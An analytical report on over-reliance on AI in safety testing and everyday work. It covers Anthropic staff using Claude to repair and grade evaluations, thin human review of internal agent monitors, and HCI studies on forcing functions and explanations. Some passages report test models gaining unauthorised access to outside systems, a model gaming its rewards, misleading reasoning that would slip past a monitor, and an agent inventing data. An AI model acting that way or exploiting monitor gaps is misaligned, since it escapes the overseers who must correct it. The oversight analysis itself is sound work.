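Over-reliance on a model can make a safety test inaccurate even if the model has no hidden goals. Suppose a company will add stricter safeguards if a model solves at least 60% of 50 dangerous tasks, and the model solves 33, or 66%. The scoring program crashes the night before the deadline, and an engineer asks the model for a fix. The fix gets the program running again but causes it to mark five correct answers as failures. The score is now 28 out of 50, or 56%, and the company releases the model with weaker safeguards. If the engineer had scored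 20 of the 50 answers by hand, she would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one of the five mistakes. She didn't check because the program was running again and the score was the one the company had hoped for. A mistake that raised the score would probably have attracted more attention, because it would have delayed the release.

Anthropic also acknowledged this more ordinary danger, writing that teams short of time "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but it didn't describe the mitigations there.

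Two people still made the final decision about safeguards: the chief executive and the officer in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. They decided after specialist teams had reported on the model's capabilities and a separate internal team had criticised the report. This makes clear who is accountable, but the two executives can't rerun the tests, so they depend on the staff who ran them.

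Anthropic could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether Opus 4.6 had reached an important threshold, the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools.

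METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later questioned this kind of evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a risk report that Anthropic issued the same month, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

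### When Claude rates Claude's work

Anthropic's 2025 staff study relied on people's accounts of their own work, but several of the company's 2026 figures rely on Claude's ratings of Claude. Some of these figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, and others from a September post that Raj summarises in *AI is now building AI*.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | How it reached the figure |
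|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Records of who or what wrote each line |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026 | A Claude model judged the sessions |
| How often Claude suggested a better next research step than the researcher had taken | 64% in April 2026 | A Claude model judged the suggestions |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic's own models rated the work |

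The code figure is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on a model's opinion. It is also high compared with Microsoft's, whose chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). But the figure doesn't measure how well anyone checked the code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company calls human review a new bottleneck.

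An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes at Anthropic before they merge. The company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is useful evidence because those bugs had got past Anthropic's engineers. However, Anthropic presents the bugs as its engineers' mistakes, and the reviewer may do worse on code that Claude wrote, since author and reviewer could have the same blind spots. If a Claude reviewer catches 30 of 90 bugs, a person who independently catches a third of all bugs would find 20 of the remaining 60, but a second Claude reviewer that misses whatever the first one missed would find none.

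Anthropic tested one of its AI judges for bias. It had picked 129 moments at which a researcher took an unproductive turn, and had asked a Claude model whether the researcher or another model had the better idea for the next step. It then repeated this with 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore didn't simply favour Claude, although it might still make the same mistakes as another model when the right choice was less clear.

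The 26% figure for August comes from a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. The February figure was under 1%. A lenient rater could have inflated the August figure. If the true share was 15% and the rater wrongly counted 13% of the remaining work as led by Claude, the index would show 26%. But the same leniency would have produced a figure of at least 13% in February, so it can't explain the rise unless the rater changed or borderline tasks became more common. The rise is probably real, but the August level is less certain.

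According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method for such measurements. OpenAI published some comparable data in September 2026. Its number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI cautioned that its available computing power had also grown. Counting experiments doesn't require a model to evaluate the work, but the count doesn't show how much of the work people still did.

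### Fifty cases a week

Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. One automated monitor examines every action before it happens, and another reviews the agents' work afterwards. The second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them.

Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People would therefore see roughly one in every one to two million. Because they see the highest-priority cases, this is much better than a random selection of the same size. But reading flagged cases can only reveal false alarms. To find out what the monitors miss, Anthropic would have to give people a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

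Adding people doesn't always improve oversight. In Anthropic's approval experiment, a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem in training, where automated monitors flagged flawed environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use too long. The company was producing new environments faster than it could vet them, and it has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

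### Who was responsible for the failed tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models being tested had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth, from January. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The test environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had supplied the models without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

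The partner's configuration was wrong, but Anthropic also monitored the evaluations too little. Anthropic wrote that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The company began the investigation that uncovered the first three incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem, when the January incident was about six months old.

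The January incident is also relevant to the system card because it involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When Anthropic wrote in February that it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in that model, it didn't know about the incident. The incident doesn't prove that statement wrong, since the company later found no sign that any of the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. But the February finding covered only what Anthropic had examined, and nobody had looked closely at the partner's tests.

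The search for further incidents also relied on AI. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, used an AI agent and missed a set of runs that had internet access. Staff discovered these runs while assembling records for METR's outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter selected. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small sample, and a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

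Anthropic's account of who was responsible changed over these weeks. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which mainly blamed the test setup. In August it blamed both a failure of operational security and faults in the models' behaviour, and admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In its later assessment, it withdrew some strong claims from July about what the models had believed and treated the models' faults as more serious. Because Anthropic trained the models, this shifted responsibility back towards the company.

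In the August post, Anthropic wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor" to the July disclosures. That is true if it means that nobody broke through the company's own defences. But Anthropic's choices to trust the partner's configuration and to read only some of the transcripts contributed to the failure. Anthropic can be fully responsible for not checking even if the partner is fully responsible for leaving the connection open.

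On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident, which a contractor's mistake can't explain. The institute had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access for a test, a decision that somebody could defend or criticise. Anthropic had again supplied a model without cyber safeguards, and it plans a separate assessment of the case.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It resumed them after asking its partners to commit to new rules. Under these rules, partners should verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, tell the model what it may and may not access, and monitor each run so that a breach alerts a person and ends the exercise. Anthropic follows the same rules internally.

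These are sensible duties for the people who run the test, but a partner could get the promised isolation check wrong, just as it got the configuration wrong. Anthropic would need to see the results of that check or run its own monitor alongside the partner's. It has already built classifiers that can stop a run in its own evaluations, and in later tests they reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed one of the incidents because the reasoning was misleading.

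### An outside check or a way to defer

AI companies increasingly say that outsiders should help decide what is safe. In June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding regulation modelled on agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and governments need a larger role.

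Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely themselves, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump rejected new rules that month. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees. The voluntary White House accord on AI also provides for outside auditors.

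The case for outside checks is strong because a company can't settle doubts about its model by asking the model. Peter Wildeford, a commentator quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, credited Anthropic with publishing more detail than most companies would, but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". He called for independent evaluators with "real authority". Anthropic's disclosure that staff used the model to repair its tests alerts outsiders to the problem but doesn't let them inspect the repairs.

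Competition gives AI companies another reason to rely on outsiders. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. It says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A regulator could make all of them stop on the same terms, which no company can do by itself.

Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A sceptic could say that the company was calling for others to act while it carried on. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere, since a real warning can also be good publicity. Anthropic has also stopped parts of its own work without waiting for anyone else, which is a better reason to doubt the sceptical view. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs that a model was gaming its rewards. In April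 it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

Such pauses show that a company can make many safety decisions without outside permission. Anthropic can decide how long staff have to test a model, who inspects repairs to the scoring software and whether a release waits for an outside review. Halting the development of new models would set a company back far more, so the pauses don't prove that one could safely stop alone. Asking government to set the pace is a reasonable response to the race between companies, but it doesn't excuse rushing a test.

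Outside checks also depend on what the company lets people see. In November 2026, METR used internal data and staff interviews to analyse how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that AI development there was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate was uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The published analysis left out some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

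Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. He accepted that the heavy redactions made its work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That concern is fair, but it means readers now have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, instead of Anthropic's account of its own research. This is an improvement because METR has less reason to want a particular answer, though full publication would be a bigger one.

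### If the outsider is late, silent or wrong

If an AI company has a stated duty to act even when outsiders are late, silent or wrong, it is using them as a check and has kept its own responsibility. Without that duty, it may only be deferring to them, either by waiting for them to act or by blaming them.

Outside reviews are often late. METR's review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it didn't apply to the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had committed in advance to write a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not anybody had settled how capable the new model was. But the company planned to publish the Opus 4.6 report shortly after launch, so publication didn't delay the release.

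Governments may stay silent or refuse to act, as Trump did, so an AI company's safeguards should work without them. Anthropic's conditional statement about pausing does not meet this standard, because it requires nothing of the company if its competitors carry on. Embedding evaluators comes closer, since Anthropic can do that without a new law. An auditor under a voluntary accord would meet the standard only if the company had said beforehand how it would respond to a bad finding or to an audit that was never delivered.

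In the cybersecurity tests, the outside partner was wrong about its environment, which wasn't isolated, and Anthropic had no reliable way to notice. The new rules make another such mistake less likely, but they are adequate only if they also require Anthropic to stop a run that the partner has wrongly declared safe.

METR's November analysis is a current example of the same problem. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company's AI research had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, though Anthropic might have good reasons to disagree. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. Anthropic has to judge whether it has crossed the threshold even if METR's estimate is wrong, and if it agrees with Cotra, it has to say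 what it will do differently.

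## Interfaces that ask users to think

Outside evaluators may examine an AI company's models, but usually only the user checks the output. The steps an interface requires can affect how well users do this.

Suppose a manager has to decide today whether to renew a contract with a haulage company. The contract runs to 40 pages, and an AI assistant has summarised it in ten key terms. According to the summary, either side can end the contract with 30 days' notice. In fact, clause 18 lets the haulier leave with 30 days' notice but requires the manager's company to give 180. The manager also knows that the warehouse the haulier serves will close in four months, which the contract doesn't mention. Even if she renews and gives notice the same day, her company will pay for two months of lorries it can't use.

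### A click or a contribution

The manager's screen might show the summary above two buttons, "accept" and "reject". She only has to click one, so she can finish without opening the contract, and the record will look the same whether she spent an hour or a second on the decision.

A design can instead ask the user to contribute something, such as a judgement, a reason or a fact that the assistant lacks. It might ask her how long the company will need the haulier. Once she types "until the warehouse closes in four months", she has an obvious reason to check the notice period.

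Asking a user why she agrees with the contract summary will soon produce empty answers such as "looks fine". It is better to ask something she can get wrong, such as which clause sets her company's notice period. The summary doesn't give the clause number, so she has to open the contract, where the answer is next to the words that contradict the summary. But if every contract comes with the same question, she may learn to find the number without reading the clause, much as developers learn to click through approval prompts.

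### Answering before the AI does

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes the user think before accepting an AI answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, which uses checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking a doctor to explicitly rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

In one experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it misidentified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate a quarter of the time. In the plain designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

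| | No AI | AI, plain designs | AI, forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both the ingredient and the replacement right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient. But nearly half still followed the AI, and people without AI did much better on the same meals.

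Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed, so the forcing designs probably lowered it when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages gives an accuracy on those meals of about 72% with the plain designs and 67% with the forcing designs. If the same gains and losses applied elsewhere, forcing people to think would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that was wrong one time in 50, it would lower overall accuracy by four or five percentage points. The loss should be smaller for the manager, who can look up the notice period in the contract.

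Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings suggest only mild dislike. When people rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, the forcing designs averaged 3.62 and the plain designs 3.78, and the difference was not significant. People found the forcing designs more complex but did not find the task more difficult. More worryingly, higher ratings for trust and preference went with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A company that picks the interface its staff say they like could therefore pick the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

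The benefits also differed between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait, and from 3% to 6% among those who scored low. The smaller increase could easily be chance. For the ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The experiment therefore supports the worry that forcing functions mainly help people who already like to think, but only for the harder, two-part answer.

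The manager can't write her own summary before seeing the assistant's, because that would take longer than working without an assistant. She could instead answer two of the ten questions the summary covers before she reads it. Picking them at random would give her a one in five chance of including the notice period, but she knows about the warehouse, so her chance should be much better if she picks the two that matter most to the decision.

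Her answers would also help the company learn how often the assistant is wrong, which most offices don't know. If one term in 50 is wrong, her 200 answers on 100 contracts should reveal about four errors, enough for a first estimate of how far to trust the assistant.

Answering first also carries a risk. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before they can see a language model's output, but it leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or tie people to a wrong first answer. For example, the manager might skim clause 18 and write down the haulier's 30 days. The summary would then show the same wrong figure, and she would be more confident in it than if she had never looked at the clause.

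Researchers also measure reliance by having people answer before they see the AI's answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams agree on a guess and then see guesses from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. They can keep their guess, adopt one of the AI guesses or give a new answer. The paper describes the change between the two answers as the causal effect of the AI, which is slightly too strong, because a team given a second chance might change its mind without any AI.

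### Waiting for the answer, or asking for it

A delay demands less of the user. The manager would open the contract and see a message that the assistant was still working on the summary. Ideally, she would use the 30 seconds before it appeared to form her own view, then test the summary against it. In an on-request design, the user clicks a button to see the summary. Buçinca and colleagues included this design because people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, and because someone who chooses to see an explanation may engage with it more.

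The experiment found no significant differences between answering first, waiting and asking. The 48% in the table is an average over all three, so it can't be taken as the effect of answering first. The experiment also can't show what people did while they waited. The manager might well spend the 30 seconds on her email, and at 50 summaries a day the delay would add up to 25 minutes whether or not she used it to think.

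In film quizzes run by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who had to request the AI's advice did about as badly as people who saw it automatically. This gives little reason to expect much from adding a request button. People who use an assistant at work have usually asked for its answer already, so another button may only add a click.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Before summarising a contract, an assistant might show a manager its plan to identify the parties, extract the key terms, compare them with the company's standard terms and write the summary. She could then correct a wrong approach early. But a plan can look as convincing as a finished summary, and people may accept it just as uncritically.

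Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such plans reduce over-reliance. They say the 2021 experiment asked people why an AI's suggestion might be wrong, but none of its designs did that. Their own experiment came closer by requiring people to examine the AI's approach.

In the main study, 214 people in the UK and the US worked through five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Each task came with a plan and a draft that the researchers had generated with GPT-4o. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans, and the drafts repeated it. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through the forcing function, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted them as over-relying if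 their feedback accepted work that contained an error.

The "assumptions" group had to choose at least one step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed, by picking from a list or writing their own answer. In the manager's case, a good answer would be that the assistant assumed the same notice period for both sides. The "what if" group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group only clicked "proceed".

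The abstract overstates the result when it concludes that the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a significant difference (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from the people who had only clicked "proceed". The comparison therefore doesn't show that the assumptions questions reduced over-reliance more than asking no questions.

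A bigger problem is that the two analyses of accuracy ranked the groups in exactly opposite orders. Ghosh and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of all five tasks on which a person's feedback correctly noted an error or the absence of one. They first compared the groups directly, then used a statistical model to adjust for the task, thinking style and experience with AI.

| Questions | People | Rank in the direct comparison | Accuracy in the adjusted model |
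|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1st | 33% |
| Both | 59 | 2nd | 42% |
| None | 60 | 3rd | 52% |
| What if | 50 | 4th | 58% |

Ghosh and colleagues treat the two analyses as consistent. Adjustment can change a ranking, but a complete reversal is suspicious, and the model also reverses the result for the tasks: people did worse on those with planted errors in the direct comparison, but better on them in the model. The most likely explanation, though only a guess, is that the model counted mistakes as correct answers. If so, adjusted accuracy would be 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the control group, and the questions would look better than they do in the main results. The appendix also gives two very different significance levels for the comparison between these two groups (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33). Until somebody corrects the analysis, the experiment can't show whether either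 kind of question is better than a "proceed" button.

The results on effort and opinion are clearer. Average mental load didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who answered both kinds of question found them more helpful than people who answered only one kind did, but their over-reliance wasn't significantly lower. As in the food experiment, people's preferences were a poor guide to which design reduced over-reliance.

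Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people as they tried the designs. Six preferred the assumptions questions overall, and four preferred the what-if questions. One participant, unsure how to begin checking a draft, used the assumptions questions to notice that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source. Another said that the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process". Both kinds of question led some people to return to source documents they had barely looked at. This effect would probably be the most useful one for the manager, because a question about the assistant's assumptions helps her much more if it gets her to open clause 18 than if she only speculates about how the assistant thinks.

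Participants in the main study often examined more steps of a plan than required, so they weren't yet treating the questions as an obstacle. But each session lasted only about an hour, and participants could earn a bonus for good feedback. The manager might simply pick the first option in the list by her three-hundredth contract.

### Why explanations often fail

In most earlier experiments, explanations left over-reliance unchanged or increased it, although in theory they let people reject an assistant's bad reasons. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't evaluate its content. In the manager's case, the summary might add that the contract "gives both sides flexibility, so either can leave at 30 days' notice". This sounds reasonable, and she would still have to read the contract to discover that it is false.

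In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's output against the benefit, as in the simple model of what a check is worth. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. In many earlier experiments, verifying the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

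They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI chose the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line showing its path through the maze, and the line went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

In small and medium mazes, this line made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance, because following a line is far easier than solving such a maze from scratch. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, since people had to trace them through the maze step by step. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

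An exploratory study made the AI's errors as obvious as possible by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. With so few people, the true rate may not be zero, but the result suggests that people will reject a wrong answer if they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

The equivalent for the manager would be to show the text of clause 18 beside the summary's claim, with "180 days" highlighted. At 15 seconds for each of the ten terms, she could check the summary in two and a half minutes, instead of spending perhaps an hour on the full contract. This design also avoids much of the objection to friction, because it reduces her work.

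But explanations were unusually easy to check in the mazes, because a wrong path always had to cross a wall. A language model can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer, or highlight the wrong clause, such as one that allows 30 days for paying invoices. Highlighting also doesn't reveal omissions, such as an automatic renewal that the summary leaves out.

### Warnings, stated uncertainty and sources

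Tests with real language models have had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice.

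One group saw the advice alone. A second saw the same advice followed by a fixed reminder to verify it. A third saw words in red or pink where the model's uncertainty about its wording was higher. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

On the logic questions, participants were right 36% of the time on their own and 46% after seeing the advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, they would have reached 62%. None of the three added designs improved accuracy significantly over plain advice. Highlighting and the missing answer both made people less likely to follow wrong advice. People also seemed to follow right advice less often with these designs, but that drop was not significant.

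Only the reminder improved the balance between following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and only on the logic questions. This is surprising, because the reminder was the crudest design and printing "Verify" beside each instruction made no significant difference in Skitka's cockpit experiment. The reminder may have worked because it was new to participants. Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a fixed warning over time, and their median participant finished in under ten minutes. The food experiment took about 15 minutes and most of the maze studies about 20, so none of these results shows how well a design works after months in an office.

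All participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, so it can't show whether answering first helps. But it suggests that answering first isn't enough, because participants still fell 16 points short of the accuracy they could have reached.

Coloured words show where the model gave several possible next words similar probabilities, which can happen because the words are synonyms rather than because a fact is in doubt. In the haulage summary, "end" and "terminate" might have had similar probabilities, while "30" had a high one. The manager would then see a harmless verb in red and the wrong number in black.

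A stated confidence level is useful only if the model can estimate its own accuracy. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported that language models systematically failed to convey how uncertain they were, which could lead people to rely on wrong output. Even an accurate figure may make little difference. One of the plain designs in the food experiment displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and people did no better with it than with an explanation alone. A note that the assistant couldn't determine whether clause 18 sets the same notice period for both sides would probably help the manager more, because she would know where to look.

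The evidence for showing users sources is stronger. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. Most forcing functions make people more sceptical of everything, whereas a source can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This fits the maze studies, since a good source makes a claim easier to check. Participants also took inconsistencies within an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

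According to the paper, junk sources or broken links presumably won't help. A good source doesn't help either if nobody opens it. Moffatt relied on the answer from Air Canada's chatbot even though it linked to the page that contradicted it. Quoting the relevant clause on the same screen as the answer is therefore safer than linking to it.

### Assistants that object or ask questions

An assistant could also act more like the colleague in purchasing who would have asked the analyst why she was using the whole group's revenue. Before summarising the contract, it might ask the manager how long she expected to need the haulier. It could then point out that she wants to leave in four months but the contract requires six months' notice. Her answer gives the assistant a fact that isn't in the contract, and the objection shows her why that fact matters. She has to do extra work only when there is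 a conflict.

This works only if the assistant has read clause 18 correctly. An assistant that misreads the notice period as 30 days will see no conflict with the warehouse closing in four months, and might reassure her. Asking about her plans gives the assistant context it may lack, but she still needs the quoted clause to catch a misreading.

Too many objections would also make her stop reading them. If the assistant raises five objections to each of 20 contracts and only one of the 100 matters, she has to search through them all to find it. One objection that names the clause, the conflict and the likely cost would help her more.

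Wharton Human-AI Research's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* (2026), a webinar summary, recommends that companies build tools that ask follow-up questions and require employees to explain their reasoning before they accept a recommendation. It cites a study by Shiri Melumad, a marketing professor, in which some people learned about a subject from ChatGPT and others from ordinary web searches. Both groups then wrote advice, and independent evaluators found the ChatGPT group's less persuasive, even when the underlying facts were identical. This suggests that people learn more when they find and combine information themselves, but the study didn't test whether questions from an assistant have the same effect.

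Research on programming offers some support. In a study of novices cited by Ghosh and colleagues, the most effective method led them through the structure of a solution step by step before revealing the full code. But that study was about keeping learners engaged, and a busy manager may not want to learn contract law. The questions in Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment weren't about facts that participants knew and the AI didn't. A better test for office work would give each manager one private fact that changes the right decision, such as the warehouse's closing date, and compare an assistant that asks for it with one that doesn't.

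### What developers tell their models about dependence

Whether an assistant questions its user also depends on how its developer wants it to behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. The constitution also compares trust in an AI with trust in a good doctor or an encyclopaedia. Such trust is appropriate if the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it became less reliable.

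In October 2025, OpenAI added a passage to its Model Spec that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant and isolation from other people. Over-reliance at work is a different problem, since a manager can accept a wrong notice period without feeling any attachment to the assistant that wrote it.

Anthropic's standard fits the workplace better, but it is hard to apply to a single answer. The manager would endorse saving an hour on a contract but not missing the 180 days, and she can't tell the two apart when she accepts the summary. She also can't adjust her trust to the assistant's reliability if she never finds out when it was wrong.

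These documents set out what the companies intend, so they aren't evidence of how the models behave. A company could test its own assistant fairly cheaply by taking 50 old contracts, writing a request about each that includes a fact conflicting with one of its clauses, and counting how often the assistant points out the conflict unprompted. It would also need some contracts with no conflict, because an assistant that objected to every contract would get a perfect score on the first 50.

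## Working rules that keep responsibility with people

An assistant can quote clause 18 beside its summary, but the company still has to decide who must read the clause. Working rules set out who checks, how much work each person gets and who may stop an AI agent. Companies can adopt these rules easily, but compliance is hard to verify because a signature or a name in a register tends to appear whether or not anybody did the work.

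### An owner who can stop the agent

If an AI agent has no owner, everyone involved in its work can reasonably say that someone else is responsible. A company can prevent this by naming one person as the owner of each agent. The owner decides what the agent may do, hears about its failures and can switch it off without asking permission. The owner also needs a deputy, since agents keep running on weekends and holidays.

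The case for this rule rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Wiles recommended it after the ALEX-3 experiment, which didn't test it. *'Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a report in which the consultancy Accenture and the Wharton School advise companies to settle who may make which decisions before agents start work. The advice is sensible, but Accenture earns money from helping companies introduce AI, and Lichtenberg mentions no comparison between companies that name owners and companies that don't.

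Giving each AI agent an owner may not be enough. Lichtenberg imagines an agent that invents an inventory figure, which causes other agents to order far too much stock. If each agent has a different owner, the owner of an ordering agent will see that it correctly followed the figure it received. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the result of the whole chain, in this case how much stock the company buys.

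Ownership of an AI agent becomes a formality when the owner lacks the time to oversee it or the power to stop it. An owner who spends 15 minutes a week on each agent needs ten hours for 40 agents, which is possible, but 50 hours for 200. Owners also tend to leave an agent running if stopping it means losing a week's deliveries, while letting it run hurts them only if it fails. A junior employee who needs a director's approval to stop an agent is mainly there to take the blame. A company can easily test whether owners have the power to stop their agents by asking each one to do so on an ordinary working day and timing how long it takes.

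### When having to answer improves judgement

Holding people accountable doesn't reliably make them more careful. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots performed no better when the researchers imposed accountability on them. Two small experiments are more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat search with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students the researchers held accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent. The half who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more with the agent, which suggests extra effort but not necessarily better checking.

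Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock, a psychologist, explained their main conclusion in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017). Most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, respect the audience but don't know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. It also helps if they believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy.

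These conditions make sense because they rule out easier ways of coping with scrutiny. If the analyst's manager has already said that he likes a supplier, she can satisfy him by agreeing, so she has little reason to search the annual report for problems. If he instead questions her after she has recommended the supplier, she will probably focus on defending the recommendation. But if she learns on Monday that an auditor whose opinion she doesn't know will ask on Friday how she reached her figures, her best preparation is to look for objections herself.

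Professionals who are held accountable also seem to sometimes emphasise information that the people they answer to will accept over the most accurate information. *Do the Right Thing* describes this happening in a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. A manager who wants a quick approval could therefore get one from an analyst who feels fully accountable to him.

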